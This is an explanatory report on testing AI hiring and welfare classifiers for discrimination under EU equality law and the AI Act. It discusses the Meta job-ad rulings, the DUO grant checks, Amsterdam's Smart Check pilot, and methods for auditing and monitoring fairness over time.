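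On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary was discriminating indirectly by gender. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, describes the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The tests were enough to presume discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut that presumption. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it found, and that Meta had not shown it did so.

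That duty may be the most important part of the ruling for testers. A company that does not measure disparities has no measurements of its own to answer someone else's, and the Institute treated the lack of monitoring as a failing in its own right.

The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by two French women's organisations and Global Witness. According to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), which does not name the platform, 94% of the people who saw an advert for a childcare job were women, and 85% of those who saw one for a pilot were men. The Défenseur des droits recommended that the platform make its job adverts non-discriminatory within three months.

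Meta has said little in public about the substance. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025) quotes an earlier statement that the company does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the French decision, and HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reported that a spokesperson said the company was assessing its options.

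Global Witness hadn't targeted anyone, so the ban on targeting is no defence to the complaint. Meta would do better to argue that women click on childcare adverts more often than men do, and that showing people adverts they are likely to click on is a legitimate aim. It would still have to show that such a skewed audience was necessary. That could be difficult, since Dotto reports that Meta has already changed its algorithm for job adverts in the United States.

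Both bodies called the discrimination indirect, which is a little surprising. According to the Dutch ruling, Meta acknowledged that gender can be one of the algorithm's data points. If a user's recorded gender changes which jobs she sees, there is a good argument that this is direct discrimination, which Meta could not justify by citing users' clicks. Indirect discrimination was presumably easier to establish from outside the company, because doing so required only the algorithm's outputs.

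The figures also need a baseline, which is the share of men and women among the users who could have seen the adverts. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the French childcare advert, a woman was about 16 times as likely as a man to see it. No plausible baseline would explain a disparity that large, so neither body needed a precise threshold. The rulings therefore give little guidance on a gap of 6 points.

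Neither decision is binding. Experts told Dotto that a Dutch court would have to take the Institute's findings into account if the dispute went further.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

The case of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, concerns ethnic origin. Dutch students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and from 2012 DUO used a risk profile to choose whose address to check. The profile was based on students' type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home, but not their ethnic origin.

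In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about 376 students accused of abusing the grant and learned that nearly all had a migration background. This was a good reason to investigate, but weak statistical evidence, because people who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checked. The journalists' figure also left out the students whom DUO had not checked. The audit described earlier used figures from the national statistics office to interpret its clusters, and these provided a better comparison.

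The education minister apologised in March 2024 after an outside investigation found that the checks had indirectly discriminated. Later that year, the government set aside 61 million euros to compensate more than 10,000 students.

Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but DUO also had to justify its criteria, and it had never properly substantiated them. The fraud it had uncovered would not have been enough to justify them, because an agency that mainly checks vocational students will mainly catch vocational students, even if all students cheat equally often. DUO also needed to check a random sample to find out whether the profile worked.

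A claimant might still have had trouble before the Court of Justice. Dutch statistics define migration background by where people and their parents were born, and the Court held in *Jyske Finans* that a country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. The Dutch figures are probably better evidence than the claimant had in that case, because they cover whole groups rather than one person's birthplace, but the objection still has some merit.

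### What each test result can prove

Applied to the CV example, the tests in the earlier sections would support different parts of a claim or a defence:

| Result | What it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of all men and 34% of all women shortlisted | A presumption of indirect sex discrimination, especially if the gap recurs | Whether the gap is large enough, and whether the employer can justify it |
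| 40% of men over 50 and 26% of women over 50 shortlisted | A stronger presumption | Whether the court accepts the narrower comparison |
| 3-point gap for the graduate scheme, none for branch jobs | The employer's claim that the job stream explains part of the gap | Whether the employer steered women towards the scheme |
| 70% of qualified men and women shortlisted | The employer's claim that the screener is appropriate | Whether the label is reliable, and whether a less harmful screener would work as well |
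| Decision changes when only the applicant's sex changes | A presumption of direct discrimination | How often this happens with real applications |
| Decision never changes when only the applicant's sex changes | The employer's claim that the screener ignores stated sex | Indirect discrimination through other features |
| Gap lies within a 10-point tolerance | The employer's claim that the gap is not larger than that | Whether a court would accept a smaller gap as harmless |
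| No significant gap among a few dozen applicants | Very little | Almost everything |

None of these results proves a case on its own. The claimant would probably benefit most from showing both a gap in selection rates and a specific cause, such as the penalty for career breaks, because the employer then has to defend that criterion instead of the screener in general.

### Women over 50 and other combinations

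The best evidence for the woman over 50 is the disparity for sex and age combined, but the Court of Justice's ruling on combined grounds does not help her. In *Parris* (2016), an Irish pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Mr Parris could not meet this condition because Irish law did not recognise same-sex partnerships until he was over 60. The Court held that if a rule does not discriminate by sexual orientation or by age taken separately, it cannot do so through their combined effect.

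A literal reading would leave every black woman in the fairness gerrymandering example unprotected, because the classifier treats both sexes and both races equally on average. The applicant in the CV example, however, can claim sex discrimination and compare only people over 50, which gives rates of 26% for women and 40% for men. Wachter and colleagues note that the Court has accepted a disadvantaged group made up of only some men, so a group of only some women should be acceptable too. The employer would answer that it applied the screener to everyone, and that *Allonby* therefore requires a comparison of all applicants.

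The law may be moving towards recognising discrimination on combined grounds. The 2023 directive on pay transparency explicitly recognises discrimination based on a combination of sex and another ground, although it only covers pay. In France, the Défenseur des droits already uses an intersectional approach in some cases, for example where firms reject Muslim women who wear headscarves. In another case, a babysitting agency hired a man at the age of 53 and later dismissed him. The Défenseur found both age and sex discrimination, but could not establish that the two had worked together, because the agency's staff data did not show age and sex in combination. If a company never produces such combined figures, a claim of intersectional discrimination can be impossible to prove.

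The EU equality directives do not cover every characteristic that national law protects. French law, for example, also prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability. In another 2025 decision, the Défenseur des droits examined a French platform for online micro-tasks, with help from researchers who analysed its algorithms. It found that an opaque rating system risked indirectly discriminating against workers on this ground.

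### Correcting a model by group

An employer that finds a gap may want to remove it by lowering the cut-off for women. If the number of interviews stays the same, about 29 men would lose their interviews when selection rates are made equal. Any of these men could argue that a woman with the same score got an interview and that he was refused one only because of his sex, which is the definition of direct discrimination.

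EU law allows some positive action in favour of an underrepresented sex, but the Court of Justice has kept it within limits:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because an individual man could still win if specific reasons tilted the balance in his favour.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for women who were less qualified than the men they beat.

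The Dutch conditions are similar. Guidance from the College voor de Rechten van de Mens requires preferential treatment to be temporary, proportionate to the disadvantage, and announced in the job advert. Candidates also have to be equally suitable, and the College found against the University of Groningen for not assessing whether they were. A lower cut-off applied automatically to every woman looks much more like *Kalanke* than *Marschall*.

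Adjusting women's scores would arguably remove a disadvantage rather than grant a preference if the screener underestimates women because it was trained on biased ratings. A woman with a score of 48 may then be as well qualified as a man with a score of 52, and treating the two scores alike would treat equally qualified people differently. A gap in selection rates alone would not show that the screener underestimates women, so the employer would need solid evidence, ideally from new ratings by people who did not know the applicants' sex.

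In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered the dating app Breeze, whose algorithm was likely to show people of non-Dutch origin to other users less often. It ruled that Breeze would not be discriminating if it took measures to prevent this. The ruling is encouraging for developers who want to correct disparities, but it does not establish that every method of correction is lawful. The case also differs from hiring, where there may be a fixed number of interviews to distribute.

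Article 4a of the AI Act allows some organisations to process sensitive data to correct bias, but that permission doesn't extend to treating people differently because of the data. As in the United States, it is safer to change the screener for everyone, for example by retraining it on better labels. The employer can use data on sex to find the problem and check that the change worked, without giving the screener any applicant's sex when it makes a decision.

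### How equality bodies can get documents and tests

Few people who experience discrimination seek help or take legal action. In a French survey cited by the Défenseur des droits, only 4% of those who said they had been discriminated against while looking for work had contacted an association, a lawyer, the Défenseur or the police, or had gone to court. Tackling discrimination therefore depends heavily on equality bodies, the public institutions that each EU country has to promote equal treatment and help victims.

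Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies two powers. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), Equinet's guide for these bodies, explains how the powers work in the Act's original version. An equality body can demand any documentation that the Act requires companies to keep, if it needs the documentation for its work. If this is not enough, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system and can take part in evaluating it.

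Only bodies that their government has named for this purpose have these powers. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that requests for documents should also go through the market surveillance authority, so an equality body should check the amended wording before it writes to a provider. The powers will be of limited use in recruitment cases until December 2027, when providers of CV screeners must start keeping the documentation.

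National law can fill some of the gap. The Défenseur des droits can already obtain information from private companies and open an investigation without a complaint, as it did with the micro-task platform after a tip from the French data protection authority. Its decisions are not binding, but if a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can set a deadline and then publish a report naming the company. It can also present its analysis to courts, as it did 120 times in 2025.

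The right to request a test may help the woman over 50 more than the documents would. The provider's file might contain only selection rates for men and women at a cut-off the employer never used. Her equality body could request a test that measures the rates by sex and age at the cut-off that excluded her.

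## Testing again after deployment

Providers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are records they did not use for training. The result applies to one version of the classifier, at particular cut-offs, for one set of people. All of these can change once an employer starts using the classifier, and recruiters may not act on its output as the provider expected.

### How a test result goes out of date

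Suppose next year's applicants resemble this year's, except that half the women are over 50 instead of a quarter. If the unchanged CV screener still shortlists 36.7% of the younger women and 26% of the older ones, the selection rate for all women falls to 31.3%. The gap between men and women grows from 6 percentage points to 8.7.

Equal error rates don't prevent this. If 30% of next year's women were qualified instead of 40%, the gap would double to 12 points even if the true and false positive rates stayed at 70% and 10% for both sexes.

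Raising the cut-off from 50 to 75 would lower the impact ratio to 0.40. A tester who had set a tolerance only in percentage points would not notice, because the gap would still be 6 points.

Retraining produces a new model, even if the product keeps its name. If the new training data come from people the old model selected, the new model may repeat the old one's mistakes.

Recruiters can add a disparity or remove one. Suppose they reject 48 of the 480 shortlisted men and 68 of the 272 shortlisted women. Then 36% of male applicants and 25.5% of female applicants get an interview, a ratio of 0.71, while a test of the screener alone still gives 0.85. The employer should therefore record the screener's output and the final decision separately, and test both.

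### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a classifier that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and described what happened in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of the statistics come from Lighthouse Reports' separate account of the methods, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

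Selection by this model was a burden for applicants, because investigators could then request their bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. According to a city official's figures, more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

The model computed a risk score from 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They also removed age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients. In March 2022, the council advised the city to drop the project, arguing that such checks were disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

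The training data were 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

To measure fairness, the city chose the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by *everyone* in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

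| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city measured the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. This was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. The false positive rate, which is the proportion among only those applicants who needed no investigation and so could be wrongly flagged, was 70% higher. The second gap is larger because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. Even if the city had equalised the false positive share at 13.7%, a non-Dutch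 applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap by citizenship, the city found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

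The developers then reweighted the training data. Among people who had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among people who hadn't, they did the opposite. This weakens the association between nationality and the label, so features that hint at nationality help the model less.

On the earlier applications, reweighting nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had never tested for parenthood, and the journalists found this gap later.

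In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The direction of the bias changed:

| | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by sex | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| Original model | Men (by 14%) | Non-Dutch (by 30%) |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Men | About equal |
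| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (by 22%) | Dutch |

Nobody has established why the model flagged too many people and now wrongly flagged different groups. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, because far more people needed investigation in the training data than in real life. That would explain the excess flags, but not the change in which groups were wrongly flagged.

Some of the reversal may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 points, which includes zero. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be hard to attribute to chance.

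Accounts of the pilot also differ on the model's performance. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both comparisons are hard to check because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no results from caseworkers on the same applications.

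The project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

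In effect, the city required evidence that the model was fair, as an equivalence test does. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping meant returning to a manual process with biases of its own. Those biases are a good reason to correct the manual process, but they only weakly support keeping a model that had not been shown to be fairer. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

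The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still gives the pre-pilot result that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also lists Smart Check as out of use. Anyone who publishes a fairness result should give the model version and the dates of the data, and update the result after a new test.

Data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their code to the city, which ran it and returned the totals. Other outside testers could use the same arrangement, although it requires trust. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data.

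### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A sequential test lets the tester check the evidence after every person and stop as soon as it supports a verdict. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, published in June 2026, uses this procedure:

1. The tester sets a tolerance, δ, and a maximum number of people.
2. The tester draws a person at random and records their group and the classifier's decision.
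3. A program finds the pair of selection rates that best fits all the decisions so far, once among pairs with a gap above δ and once among pairs with a gap of δ or less. It then calculates Λ = log(L₁ / L₀), where L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of the observed decisions under the first and second pair.
4. If Λ reaches 2.77, the tester stops and reports a violation. If it falls to −1.56, the tester stops and reports compliance. Otherwise, the tester draws another person.
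5. If the tester reaches the maximum or runs out of people first, the result is inconclusive.

If the test were still running after all 2,000 applicants in the CV example, Λ would be about −1.7 at a tolerance of 10 points, 0.1 at 5 points and 1.7 at 2 points. The tester would report compliance at 10 points and reach no verdict at the other two.

The boundaries are set for a 5% risk of wrongly reporting a violation and a 20% risk of wrongly reporting compliance. They come from a simpler kind of test, so the actual risks may differ. A company that has to prove its system is fair should swap the two risks. The boundary for compliance would then be −2.77, and the CV screener would not pass even at 10 points.

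The researchers tried the method on neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of 5 points between men and women and a maximum of 4,000 people. They also tested scores and logits. A logit is the number that the network converts into a score between 0 and 1. For one of the networks, these are the average numbers of people tested over 20 runs:

| Data | Gap in selection rates | Using decisions | Using scores | Using logits |
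|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult census data | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

Tests on scores and logits gave faster results, but they compare group averages instead of selection rates. In the CV example, men's and women's average scores differ by only 3 points out of 100, so a tester who allowed a difference of up to 5 in both average scores and selection rates would find a violation only in the selection rates.

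Gaps close to the tolerance were much harder to judge. On the Adult data, the same network's true positive rates differed by 7.5 points. The decision test detected this violation in only 20% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest. Using scores or logits did not reliably help.

A test that always used everyone available was right every time, but it had an unfair advantage over the sequential test. Only 3,362 people had a positive true outcome, and the test used all of them, as the researchers had when they calculated the correct answer.

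Sequential tests suit an auditor who can query a fixed model on a random sample. After deployment, applicants don't arrive in random order, and if the employer changes the cut-off during the test, the test statistic Λ combines evidence about two different systems. The tester should restart the test after every such change.

### Audits that survive an update

A full audit can take months, and the provider may want to update its model in the meantime. One earlier method required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that this requirement restricts the model so much that hardly any useful update is possible.

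Ajarra and Basu ask which updates preserve the gap in selection rates. The provider tells the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current model's gap from a random sample and looks for candidates with the same gap, called the "prospect class". Weak auditing requires finding one such model, while strong auditing requires finding all of them. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible with enough data if the list of candidates is finite, but that strong auditing is impossible for some infinite sets of very flexible models.

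However, the guarantee covers only one metric and one population. An updated CV screener that shortlisted 272 women under 50 and no older women would keep the women's selection rate at 34%. If the men's rate stayed at 40%, the new screener would belong to the prospect class. The method also preserves any existing gap, even a large one.

For now, the most practical use of this idea is to list the planned versions and cut-offs in advance and test each one for every group. Planning ahead also makes a later change less likely to count as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

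### Monitoring under the AI Act

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act. The article doesn't mention selection rates, but a provider that treated discrimination as a risk before release can hardly check this without measuring discrimination again.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Commission originally had to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The amended article requires it only to issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. A legal alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes this template as voluntary. According to a Council of the European Union document, the proposal dropped the prescribed plan so that providers would have more flexibility.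 Providers will have only three months between the guidance deadline and the start of the duties for recruitment and credit systems, so waiting for the template would be unwise.

Providers will depend on deployers for much of the data. Article 4a bans sharing sensitive data, so employers may have to send providers only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists.

The provider may also have to report a bad result. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report such an incident immediately after establishing that the system caused, or probably caused, it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. A 6-point gap is not in itself a breach, but a provider that also finds an unjustified penalty for career breaks should take legal advice quickly. Until it has informed the authorities,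 the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later investigation.

The authority that receives the report must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the relevant equality bodies. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies request documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from the company.

### When to retest

The Act sets no interval for fairness tests. A workable plan for the CV screener would be to retest in these cases:

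- **Before any change to the model, the cut-off or the type of job.** For a new model or cut-off, the employer should run the old and new versions on the same recent applicants. Differences between the results then come from the change and not from who applied.
- **When the overall selection rate or the mix of applicants shifts.** With 500 new applicants, chance alone would rarely move the overall rate more than about 5 points from 37.6%. Checking this requires no sensitive data.
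- **When recruiters start overriding the output more often, or a complaint points to a specific cause.** The employer should then test the final decisions as well as the screener's outputs.
- **At least once a year**, even if nothing seems to have changed.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. A disparity is easier to catch early, because the employer can run a new version of the classifier alongside the existing process for a few weeks without acting on its outputs.

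With 2,000 applicants each year, the year-to-year change in the gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a rise from 6 to 9 points may be due to chance. It makes more sense to compare each year's gap with the tolerance, and to pool years in which neither the screener nor the applicants changed much.

The plan should also identify who can suspend the screener and what will replace it. If recruiters would take over, the employer should test their decisions in advance too.
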